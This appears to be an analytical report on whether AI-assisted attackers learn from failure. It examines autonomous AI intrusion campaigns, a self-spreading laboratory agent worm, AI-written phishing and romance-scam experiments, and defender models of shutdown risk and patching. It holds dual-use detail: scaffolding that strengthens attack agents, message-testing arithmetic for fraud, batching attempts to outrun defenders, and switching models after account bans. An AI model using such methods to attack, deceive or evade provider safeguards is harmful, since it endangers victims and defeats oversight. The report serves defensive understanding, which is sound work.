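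Guan and colleagues ran into the same weakness. On its own, their model kept pursuing approaches that couldn't work, so they built software that reminded it what had already failed, counted consecutive failures and made it try a different idea after several. Much of the worm's ability to correct itself came from this software, so a test that gives a model only basic tools can underestimate what an attacker could get from the same model. Even with this help, 66% of failed takeovers happened because the worm chose a suitable attack but wrote it incorrectly.

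These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 recover from mistakes better, but attackers don't always have them. The attacker Unit 42 described had also tried American tools, and the researchers think the providers' safeguards probably pushed the attacker towards DeepSeek. The weaknesses of older and cheaper models may therefore matter in crime for longer than in laboratory tests.

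### Luck, weak targets and learning

The cases differ in how well they let us tell luck, weak targets and learning apart.

| Case | Who attacked | Targets attacked | Successes | What followed a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firewalls (AWS) | People with AI-written tools and plans | Unknown | Over 600 devices | A softer network |
| GitHub projects (Cohen, StepSecurity) | A self-described autonomous agent | Six or seven | Three to five | Unclear |
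| DeepSeek session (Unit 42) | An agent, after one instruction | Two products, about 100 addresses sampled for the second | None | A different product |
| GTG-1002 (Anthropic) | An agent, with human approval | About 30 | A handful | Not described |
| Laboratory worm (Guan and colleagues) | Copies of an agent, alone | 33 machines per run | 23.1 on average | Another machine, then another copy's attempt |

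Weak targets are the best-supported explanation for these campaigns' success. The firewall thieves succeeded because owners were careless, and the GitHub account attacked only the few projects its scan had picked out. Luck probably explains part of the worm's success, since a new copy could succeed where an identical one had failed. But copies also shared passwords, and the researchers don't separate the effect of sharing from that of luck.

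None of the real campaigns shows an attacker using lessons from a failure at one organisation to succeed at an unrelated one. Unit 42 reports that the attacker it describes had a system that could store successful procedures and reuse them in later sessions. This would at least allow learning from success, but Unit 42 gives no measurements of whether it raised the success rate.

The lack of learning limits which organisations are at risk more than how many. A company with good defences was at little risk from the firewall thieves, who moved on to other targets. This supports the reassuring argument for attackers of that kind, provided that the organisations where a break-in would do the most harm are also well defended. GTG-1002 gives reason to doubt that they are, because Anthropic reports that the group broke into confirmed high-value targets, including major technology companies and government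 agencies.

### What published cases leave out

Companies choose which of these cases to publish. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel ones for *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September report on operations disrupted since December 2025, and said they "aren't typical misuse", according to an Associated Press story carried by the radio station WDBO. Campaigns that failed against every target are unlikely to be included, so the published cases probably exaggerate how often AI-assisted attackers succeed.

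The AWS and Unit 42 accounts could also be wrong in the opposite direction, by missing any attackers who learn from each failure. Both companies could read the attackers' notes only because the attackers had left files exposed online. More careful attackers, who are probably also more skilled, are less likely to show up in this way.

Each AI company also sees only its own part of the market. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that dangerous attackers now stand out by how they organise work around the model and no longer by technical skill. The sample is much larger than a handful of case studies, but it includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own machine, as the worm did, would never appear in such data.

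Failed attempts are spread over many organisations, most of which see only one and have little reason to report it. The best source on these attempts is the attackers' own logs, which can show their order and what changed between them. AWS and Unit 42 both hold such material and could publish more of it, with the victims' names removed, so that others could check whether attackers' later attempts went better than their earlier ones.

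## Learning from failures in phishing, fraud and persuasion

When a phishing email fails, the sender usually gets no response and can't tell whether a filter stopped it, the recipient never opened it, or the recipient recognised the fraud. The intruders in the published cases showed little sign of learning from failure, and learning should be even harder when the target is a person.

Discussions of AI and deception often conflate the claim that AI improves by learning from its failures during a campaign with two claims that don't involve learning: that AI persuades well and that it makes a great many attempts.

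### What a failure has to reveal

A failure with one person helps with the next only if the sender observes the result, can trace it to one of its own choices, and stores the lesson, and if the two people are alike in the relevant way. In simulated phishing, an employer sends its own staff harmless fake emails and records who clicks. Even there, these conditions often fail, although the sender controls the whole experiment.

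*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 such emails sent to 19,341 employees of a large university between 2016 and 2020. Employees clicked on 12.5% of them. In the campaigns that tracked opens, they opened only about 35%. Open tracking misses some readers, but many of the emails that failed must have gone unread, so rewriting their text would have changed nothing.

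A sender can also misread a result. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, studied ten simulated phishing emails sent to 19,789 employees of a university hospital system over eight months. In two early months, Microsoft's automatic scanner followed some of the links, and the researchers had to remove these false clicks. In two other months, the email system quarantined nearly every message to one group of staff. The researchers could spot both problems because they worked with the hospital's security team. An outsider might have mistaken the scanner's clicks for victims' clicks and concluded that the quarantined emails were badly written.

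Click rates in that study ranged from 1.8% for the weakest email to 30.8% for the strongest, and two emails about staff benefits got 7.6% and 30.8%. Ho and colleagues could attribute these differences to the emails only because they had assigned the emails to staff at random. A sender who changes the wording, the story and the type of recipient all at once can't tell which change made the difference. Recipients also warn each other, which can make a good message look ineffective. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long trial with more than 13,000 simulated emails, split staff into 30 random groups partly to make such warnings less likely.

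Attackers can apply lessons about messages to new targets more easily than lessons about people. In the university data, employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Hydari and colleagues estimate that the click itself accounts for between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of that gap, and conclude that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. At the top of that range, though, the click itself would account for about two thirds of the gap. Either way, the attacker learns mostly about that one employee, which is little help with anyone else. It is a reason to target the same person again, particularly with a similar message, since repeat clicking was stronger when successive emails used similar persuasive cues.

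Storing the lesson is the easiest condition for an organisation to meet, since it can save notes, rewrite the model's instructions or retrain the model. Human fraudsters already keep such records. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of romance-baiting scams, in which a fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. Many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. They work from scripts that their managers refine, and a few insiders said that managers also share libraries of successful language-model prompts with staff. Because hundreds of people use the same scripts, the managers are well placed to notice which ones work. The interviews don't establish whether this raised success rates.

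### What it costs to learn from rare successes

Most attempts at fraud fail, so a single failure gives the sender almost no information. Suppose a message works on either 2% or 6% of people, and the sender wants to know which. A failure happens 98% of the time in the first case and 94% in the second, so one failure multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by only about 1.04, and it takes 17 failures in a row to double them. One success triples the odds in favour of the higher rate. The sender therefore learns mainly from successes, and has to go through many failures to get them.

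Now suppose he wants to compare two messages, one of which works on 2% of people and the other on 6%. Researchers usually plan such a comparison so that it has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. The number of people who must receive each message is then roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. For 2% and 6%, this gives about 370 people per message, or nearly 750 in all, of whom about 30 would fall for one message or the other.

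| Success rates to tell apart | People per message |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 60% | about 20 |
| 2% and 6% | about 370 |
| 2% and 3% | about 3,800 |
| 0.2% and 0.6% | about 3,900 |

In three of the four rows, the better message succeeds three times as often, but the number of people needed to detect the difference rises about tenfold or more each time success becomes ten times rarer. Small improvements also take many people to detect. Going from 2% to 3% would give a fraudster 50% more victims, but he would need to write to more than 7,000 people to be reasonably sure of the improvement.

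For *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, Maroni (2025) sent 28 students an email that a chain of AI agents had personalised using only their email address. About three weeks later, 27 other students received a generic email. The personalised emails got many more clicks, but with groups of this size, a test can reliably detect only a very large difference, such as between 10% and about 40%. The groups were also recruited differently. Students in the personalised group had signed up through their lecturers on security and machine learning courses, while the university's IT department had supplied the others. Maroni concludes that using the right name is essential and that a relevant topic matters a great deal, but both findings rest on subgroups of the 28 students, which are far too small to support a general rule.

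A criminal doesn't have to meet a researcher's standard of proof. If he adopts whichever message did better, about 80 people per message are enough to pick the right one nine times out of ten in the 2% and 6% example. A wrong choice costs him some income, whereas a researcher who publishes a wrong result misleads other people. The figure of 370 is therefore a fair guide to what an outside observer needs to show that a campaign has improved, but the campaign itself can learn from fewer people.

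Testing also uses up targets. In the full test, 370 people get the worse message, so the sender gets about 15 fewer victims than if he had sent everyone the better one. If he has 10,000 people to write to, he still ends up with about 585 victims, compared with 200 if he had kept to the old message. If he has only 500, he doesn't have enough people for the full test. If he splits them evenly between the two messages, he gets 20 victims, compared with 10 from sending everyone the old message and 30 from sending everyone the new one.

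The sender doesn't know beforehand that the new message is better. Most new ideas probably aren't three times as good as the old one, and testing each one takes another few hundred recipients. He has to choose between trying something new and using what already works, and trying something new is more worthwhile the more people he can reach. A mass fraudster can learn this way, but a spy who wants the files of one ministry will run out of employees to target before he learns much.

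### Training on the outcomes of earlier conversations

Research on political persuasion provides the best measurements of learning from outcomes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, chatted with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

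They used the conversations from the first experiment to make later models more persuasive. In the imitation arm, they trained models on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations. In the reward-model arm, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the most promising one. The results on two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters, were as follows.

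| Training | Change in persuasive effect | Change in share of accurate claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

The reward model raised the smaller Llama from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. On commercial models, the average gain was only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more uniform answers, which leaves the reward model less to choose between.

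This is good evidence that the outcomes of earlier attempts can improve attempts on new people. It also more weakly suggests that failures are worth keeping. Imitation used only the best conversations and had no measurable effect, while the reward model needed both weak and strong conversations to learn to tell them apart. But the two methods differ in other ways, including the dozen drafts per turn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the failures.

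The conditions for learning were also far better than a fraudster could expect. Every participant who finished rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, so even a conversation that changed nobody's mind gave a precise result, whereas a fraudster gets a yes, a no or, most often, no reply. Researchers collected the data, built the reward model and then ran new conversations, so the training happened between experiments and no model improved during a study.

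Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect by 2.29 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The reward model had added about as much to the open models after 56,283 conversations. Tailoring the arguments to personal information about the participant added 0.43 points on average. Someone who starts with a poor approach may therefore gain more from copying a published finding than from studying their own failures.

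The loss of accuracy was small in the reward-model arm but larger elsewhere. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. This seems to be because the most persuasive models made the most claims, and got more of them wrong as they did so. Deliberate invention doesn't seem to explain it, because when the researchers told a model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

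If a system learns only from whether people changed their minds, its results won't correct a tendency to make false claims. In a later study by some of the same researchers, participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether the participant felt the other side had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

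### Whether debating champions learned from defeat

The later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader, including debaters and canvassers, in 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had already held a median of about 10,000 conversations. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

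| Human persuaders | Opinion shift, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the first round, nobody told the debaters how well they were doing. Before the second, 43 of them had eight hours of coaching with a tool that contained their old conversations, each marked with how much it had changed the other person's view. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in a past conversation.

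These were highly skilled people with detailed feedback on their own failures, a strong example to copy and cash prizes. They changed how they argued, writing 19% more words per message and making 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance (the plausible range runs from −0.5 to +2.5). They learned from the feedback what to do differently, but they could not do it at the AI's scale. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

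When limited to human speed and length, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters. Its conversations had as many turns as before, but the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 to about 12. So its advantage came largely from how much information it could deliver. Its instructions were fixed and it used no lessons from its earlier conversations in the study, so the results show its skill but no improvement from one conversation to the next.

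The 2025 experiments had a similar result. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. This may be because the model answered the person's objections, which is a form of retrying on one target. But a conversation also contains far more text than one message, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for this charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Because the charity was genuine and the sum was small, we can't infer from this result how many people would send their savings to a stranger.

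Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, a median of ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later, though the earlier donations had already been made. A fraudster needs the change of mind to last only until the victim pays, whereas someone who wants to sway an election has to time the conversation well or repeat it.

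### Fraud experiments with real recipients

Gressel and colleagues also tested how well an AI agent builds the trust that romance-baiting scams depend on. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with a human and with an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, believing that both were people. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the agent and four for the human, and the volunteers reported trusting the agent more.

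With so few people, the success rates are very uncertain, and the agent's true rate could be between about a quarter and two thirds. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. The two partners also recommended different apps, which may explain some of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice. Still, the result fits the persuasion studies, and a week of messaging on people's own phones is closer to a real scam than a nine-minute survey chat.

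The agent summarized each day's conversation, so when it wrote to a volunteer on Thursday it could use what they had told it on Monday. This helps with retries on one target, but the researchers didn't build the agent to carry lessons from one volunteer to another.

All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported daily use of ChatGPT, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies that a worker then copied and pasted. None described a fully automated scam. Insiders said cost was the main barrier to full automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for the model. Workers drop unpromising targets before spending weeks on them, so their success rate partly reflects selection.

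Retrying on the same person can work surprisingly well. In the hospital study, 9.7% of staff clicked in the first month. By the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked on at least one email, and 26% on two or more. Ho and colleagues point out that people who avoid early phishing emails will not necessarily avoid later ones. The emails came a month apart and mostly told a new story each time, so someone who has just seen through a fraud may still be hard to fool with the same one the next morning. But a new message can give an attacker a real second chance with the same person.

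None of this required the sender to learn. Staff received the emails in an order fixed in advance, regardless of how they had responded to earlier ones. People, not AI, wrote the emails, and the hospital made sure its filters let them through, so the figures are a guide to how people respond but not to how many real attacks succeed.

Some newer research avoids the difficulty of sending fake phishing emails by asking people what they would do. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) compared AI-written emails with four levels of detail about the recipient's workplace. Participants knew that the messages were simulated, and "click intention" meant choosing the option to open the link in a survey. The researchers note that this is not observed clicking. An agent that improved its messages using these answers would learn what people say they would click on, which may differ from what they click on when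 they are busy.

### Why variety is not evidence of learning

In early 2026 the security company Huntress discovered EvilTokens, a service that sells criminals a ready-made system for taking over Microsoft 365 accounts. The victim signs in on a genuine Microsoft page and unknowingly gives the attacker access. According to Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* (2026), attacks of this kind were up 1,380% in the first four months of 2026 compared with the second half of 2025. In a single wave that hit 344 organisations, no two of the messages sent to lure victims were identical.

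Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026), which reported the findings in June, takes the variety as a sign that the criminals used generative AI to personalise messages at scale. That is reasonable, since few criminals would write hundreds of different lures by hand. But the variety isn't evidence that the attackers were adapting their messages to what worked.

A language model varies its wording between messages, and each recipient's details are different, so it would write 344 different lures even if it had learned nothing from the first 343. Criminals also have a reason to vary their messages even when doing so doesn't make them more persuasive, because filters look for previously seen text.

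Learning would tend to reduce variety, at least in the features that matter. A sender who found a lure that worked three times as well as the others would reuse it with new names and a few changed words. If every lure is different in every respect, each has been tried only once, and the sender learns almost nothing from one trial of a message that works on a few per cent of people. To learn from such a campaign, the sender would have to group the lures by a shared feature and compare the groups, which again requires hundreds of recipients per group.

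The count of 344 organisations includes only successful attacks. Without the failures, nobody can tell whether later lures worked better than earlier ones.

Huntress has been fairly cautious about how much AI improves attacks. Its review *Reflecting on AI in 2025* describes AI-assisted attacks as faster and noisier, "more commodity than novel", and still detectable by organisations with sound basic defences. The company sells protection against such attacks and could gain from exaggerating them, so its caution is somewhat more credible. In a later article, Huntress writes that AI is speeding up how quickly attackers' workflows can "scale and adapt". Its figures on EvilTokens support the claim about scaling.

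### What researchers have measured outside the laboratory

The evidence that AI persuades well is strong in controlled experiments and weaker elsewhere. The political conversations took place in paid surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a median of 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get from people who aren't being paid. They add that how many people a message reaches often matters more than how persuasive it is. Phishing trials with real inboxes are more realistic, but Heiding and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues disagreed about whether automated emails work as well as those a person has researched.

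Criminals' use of AI to make many attempts is well documented in the field, although the counts are rough. Huntress sees attacks on its own customers and infers the use of AI partly from the variety of the lures. Overall phishing counts, such as the 1,003,924 attacks that the Anti-Phishing Working Group recorded in the first quarter of 2025, don't separate AI-written messages from the rest. They do show that phishing was already carried out in large volumes, so a rise in the number of attempts is easier to establish than AI's share of that rise.

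No study described here measured whether an AI system got better at deceiving people during a real campaign by learning from those who refused. The closest evidence is the reward model, which improved between experiments under ideal conditions, and the scam managers' libraries of successful instructions, whose effect nobody has measured. Such learning could still happen without being detected. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 3% would take thousands of recorded attempts from both the early and the late part of a campaign, and outsiders rarely see the failures.

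Learning from failures, if it happens, is most likely where one party sees the results of many attempts. The seller of a service like EvilTokens could in principle compare results across all its customers, each of whom alone would have too few successes to learn from. Any improvement would then reach every customer, including those who had never sent a message before. AISI, which funded the 2026 persuasion study, withholds most of the transcripts because they often contain personal data and because, as Hackenburg and colleagues explain, transcripts marked with their outcomes could be used to train models to persuade.

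## How failed attempts help defenders

The sender of a failed message learns little, but the person who saw through it has the whole message and can show it to others, so defenders may learn more from failed attempts than attackers do. The strongest objection to counting each new target as another try is that a failure at one target may get the attacker caught or put the next target on guard.

### The chance of succeeding before being stopped

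Shutdown risk, *h*, is the probability that a failed attempt ends the whole campaign. If *p* is the success rate per target, each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and fails in a way that ends the campaign with probability (1 − *p*)*h*. Otherwise the attacker goes on to the next target. If he never runs out of targets, the campaign ends sooner or later in success or shutdown, and his chance of success is

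P(success before shutdown) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

| Shutdown risk per failure | 10% success rate per target | 1% | 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% | 1% |

At low success rates, the attacker has about an even chance of succeeding at least once when *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, equals *h*, the chance that a failed attempt gets the campaign shut down. If both are 1%, the campaign lasts about 50 attempts on average, so he gains almost nothing from having a million targets instead of 300. Without any shutdown risk, 300 targets would give him a 95% chance of at least one success.

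The table partly restores the reassuring argument. When each failure might end the campaign, an attacker can't make up for a low success rate by adding targets, so he has to fail less often. An agent that plans well then has a large advantage over one that relies on trying many targets.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failure has a probability *h* of getting the attacker shut down, and successes carry no risk. An attacker who wants as many victims as possible then gets an average of *p* / ((1 − *p*)*h*) before shutdown. At a 1% success rate, that is about ten victims when *h* is 0.1%, one when *h* is 1%, and one for every ten campaigns when *h* is 10%.

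Shutdown is rarely final, though, since the operator can often start again with new accounts and servers. If each campaign has a 9% chance of success, 32 independent campaigns have a 95% chance of at least one success. Each restart takes time and money, so a high shutdown risk mainly deters attackers who expect to gain little from a success.

### When every failure makes the next target safer

A failure can also help defenders without ending the campaign. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each attempt lowers the success rate of the next by 1% of its current value, to 0.99%, then 0.98%, and so on. The expected number of successes over an endless campaign is

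0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 / 0.01 = 1

The chance of at least one success is about 63%, no matter how many targets remain. The first 300 attempts account for 95% of the expected successes, and a million more targets would add only about 0.05 expected successes in total.

In general, the expected number of successes is the starting success rate divided by the rate of decline. If defenders learn ten times more slowly, so that each attempt lowers the next success rate by 0.1%, the attacker can expect ten successes. If they learn ten times faster, the expected number falls to 0.1, and his chance of any success is just under 10%.

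This ceiling exists only if the success rate keeps falling towards zero. If some targets never receive the warnings, the rate stops falling at some level above zero, and an attacker with enough targets will almost certainly succeed. Attackers may also improve during a campaign, which would offset some of the defenders' learning, but there is little evidence that they learn from failure that quickly. The attacker's chance of success depends mostly on how fast warnings spread and how many targets they miss.

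### Reports by recipients

The best evidence on reporting comes from *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a study at a company with more than 56,000 employees in fields including logistics, finance and transport. For 15 months, the company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,773 of them, and it added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages.

About 10% of the reports on an email arrived within five minutes, 20% within 15 minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that an email sent to 100 employees would draw between 8 and 25 reports, with one very likely to come in the first five minutes. The five-minute claim is a little optimistic at the lower end, because if each of eight reports has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance that at least one does is only about 57%. Within half an hour, it is about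 94%.

The employees also reported 918 real phishing emails in the last five months. The researchers searched for similar messages and found 252 campaigns totaling 28,830 emails, or about 31 for every report. They did this search afterwards, so it shows how many emails the company could have stopped, not how many it did.

Employees kept reporting throughout the study, without obvious fatigue. Those praised for a correct report went on to report more, but this comparison is weak because everyone in the praised group had already made a correct report, while the other group included people who had reported only harmless mail.

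Most individual attempts still go unreported. In the university data from Hydari and colleagues, recipients reported 5.62% of the simulated emails and clicked on 12.47%. At these rates, if recipients of the same email acted one after another and a single report protected everyone who had not yet acted, the chance that someone would click before anyone reported would be at least 69%. The real chance would be higher because a security team needs time to act on a report. However, a click doesn't always lead to a loss.

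Higher reporting rates would help defenders a lot. DomainTools (2025) quotes a finding from the telecoms company Verizon that recently trained users reported phishing emails about 21% of the time, compared with a base rate of 5%. If the click rate stayed at 12.47% and the reporting rate rose to 21%, the chance of a click before the first report would fall to about 37%. Training may not have caused the whole difference, since organisations that often train their staff may also make reporting easier.

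In a study by Lain and colleagues, employees who fell for a simulated phishing email and were then sent to an optional training page became more likely to fall for later ones. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe.

Reporting a malicious email helps protect others who share the same security team. If an attacker sends 100 emails to one company, someone will probably report one within half an hour, and the company can then delete the rest. If the attacker sends one email to each of 100 companies, just as many people may report them, but each company learns only about an email it has already received. A report protects the other companies only if someone passes it on.

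### Warnings that pass between organisations

Organisations warn others by sharing indicators of attack, such as the web address of a fake login page or the network address of an attacker's server. Browser makers collect such addresses and warn users who try to open them.

One discovered phishing address can expose much of a campaign, because attackers reuse their servers and page designs. *PhishLumos* (2025) describes a system that starts from a single address and writes rules for finding related ones. In the median campaign, its rules found every known address. They also found 77,391 addresses that the researchers hadn't known about, and 80.5% of these were later flagged as malicious by at least one security engine. The system identified campaigns a median of eight days before experts at Japan's computer emergency response centre verified them, but this doesn't show whether a warning would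 come before victims had visited the page.

Older measurements suggest that detection often came too late. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tracked 4.8 million visits by victims to phishing pages over a year from October 2018. Many of the pages loaded images from the company they imitated. The average attack lasted 21 hours from the first victim to the last. Anti-phishing organisations detected it nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings took another seven hours to reach their peak. About 62% of the visits came before detection.

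Attacks vary widely around the averages. The largest 10% accounted for 89% of the victims, and some attacks stayed online for up to nine months. If shutdown risk varies this much, the average risk is a poor predictor of how often attackers succeed. Suppose half of all campaigns face a 0.1% risk of shutdown after each failure and the other half face a 10% risk. With a 1% success rate per target, half of all campaigns would succeed before being shut down. If every campaign faced the average risk of about 5%, only 17% would.

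Recent warnings are still slow and incomplete. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) ran an automated investigator on newly registered websites throughout October 2026 and confirmed 4,042 scam sites. Four widely used protection systems, including Google's and Microsoft's, together recognised 27.5% of them at first. The researchers reported every site immediately, and a week later each system recognised between 31% and 46%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, but the four companies confirmed that the reports had helped them identify 412 sites.

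Protection depended heavily on the type of scam:

| Type of scam site | Share each system recognised after a week | Median delay across the four systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonating a bank or card company | 70% to 81% | 20 to 32 hours |
| Investment | 29% to 44% | 57 to 78 hours |
| Home improvement | 12% to 34% | 71 to 154 hours |

Initially, 61% of the sites that tried to steal login details were recognised by at least one of the four systems, compared with only 17% of the other scam sites. Warnings are therefore a risk for someone running a fake bank page, while someone selling nonexistent roof repairs can usually operate for days without one. The measured delays are probably shorter than usual, because a university reported these sites immediately, which doesn't happen with most scam sites.

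### Attempts that outrun the warning

The shutdown formula assumes that each failure has its effect before the next attempt begins. An agent that runs many copies at once doesn't have to wait. Suppose the success rate is 1%, the shutdown risk is 10%, and defenders can react only after a whole batch of attempts has finished:

| Attempts per batch | Chance of success before shutdown |
| --- | --- |
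| 1 | 9% |
| 50 | 40% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

An attacker who makes 300 attempts before anyone reacts does as well as one who faces no risk of being shut down. Likewise, defenders can't use what they learn from the first failure to protect targets that the attacker has already reached.

An attacker who makes every attempt at once can't use early failures to drop a message that isn't working or fix an error in his method. To learn from failures, he has to spread the attempts over time, which gives defenders time to learn too. Comparing two messages usually takes hundreds of recipients, so a fraudster could send messages in large batches, learning something between batches while giving defenders less time to learn than if he sent them one by one. An intruder with 30 possible targets has too few to do this.

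Acting quickly can also expose an attacker. Andrew Lohn notes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that attackers often act slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

Warnings also work less well when attempts differ from each other, as the EvilTokens lures did. But those lures all needed the victim to approve the same kind of sign-in, so an organisation that restricts that kind of sign-in doesn't have to recognise the wording.

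The firewall thieves posed a different problem because they used software that professional security testers also use. AWS says that lists of known indicators therefore have limited use, and advises organisations to look for unusual behaviour, such as a remote login from an unexpected place. It did publish two network addresses that the thieves used throughout the campaign. If someone had recognised and shared these in January, firewall owners could have blocked them, but the thieves could then have moved to new addresses.

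### Patches

A patch can make a discovered attack fail against every target if everyone installs it. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches tracks how organisations handle flaws that the US agency CISA lists as already used by attackers. SecurityWeek (2026) reports that organisations fully patched only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to fully patch one rose from 32 to 43 days.

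*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the data behind these findings, which came from Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys. Of all cases of a machine having one of these flaws, 35% were still unfixed 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. About 9%, or 47 million cases, had no near-term prospect of a fix. Qualys sells software for managing such fixes and argues that only more automation will solve the problem, but the slowdown is consistent with Verizon's other figures.

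These shares can stand in for a campaign's falling success rate. Suppose an attack that needs one of these flaws succeeds against 1% of targets when CISA lists the flaw, and that its success rate falls in proportion to the share still open. The number of targets needed for a 95% chance of at least one success then rises as follows:

| Share of cases still open | Success rate per target | Targets needed |
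| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1% | 299 |
| 35% | 0.35% | about 850 |
| 9% | 0.09% | about 3,300 |

Patching means an attacker has to try about 11 times as many targets, which might stop an intruder who spends hours on each one but not an agent that scans the internet. The 9% of targets left unpatched may be easier to attack than average, since an owner who never installs patches is likely to neglect other defences. Patches also don't help against an attacker who logs in with a common password, as the firewall thieves did.

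According to Abbasi, the median time from finding a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days while the number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, so slow patching is not mainly a sign of laziness. If AI agents find new flaws faster, defenders will have to install more patches to keep the share of flaws left unfixed the same.

### Account bans and careless attackers

Companies that provide AI models can see the attacker's side of an attack, including attempts that no target notices. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 through the group's use of Claude. A provider can refuse a request, which may lower the success rate at every target, or close the attacker's account, which may end the campaign.

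In the case Unit 42 described, the attacker had set up OpenAI's coding tool alongside several Chinese models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules. After continued attempts, OpenAI's safety systems flagged and disabled an account that it believes belonged to this campaign, before Unit 42 had shared any findings. This is consistent with the objection, since repeated failures with one provider led to the shutdown.

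But the closure ended only one account. The attacker used DeepSeek, which he accessed directly, to run the autonomous attacks, and he had other models available. An attacker banned by one provider can switch to another model, much as an intruder blocked by a hardened network can move to a softer one. If an attack runs its own model, as the laboratory worm did, there is no account to close.

The two campaigns with the best-documented failures came to light through files left open on the internet, not through their failed attacks. In the case that Unit 42 described, the attacker sent the agent a command through the messaging app Telegram, and the agent started a file server from his home folder instead of a separate one. This put his access keys, target lists and session logs on the internet. Unit 42 points out that he would not have left some of this evidence if he had worked by hand.

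An agent may raise an attacker's risk of being shut down through carelessness as well as through failed attempts. That risk grows with the length of the campaign and with each action the agent takes, whether its attacks succeed or fail.

Neither account includes enough detail to estimate *h*. If the firewall thieves tried 6,000 devices, which is only a guess, they kept operating through about 5,400 failures, and the shutdown risk per failure was probably below 0.06%. Even that estimate would be biased low, because security companies rarely write about campaigns that end after a handful of failures.

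### How attacks and defences scale at one target

Lohn studies what happens when a single target faces a huge number of capable attackers. In his simplest model, which he calls a blockade, an attacker has to defeat *n* defences in the same attempt, and each defence fails with probability *f*. The chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − *f*^*n*)^*N*

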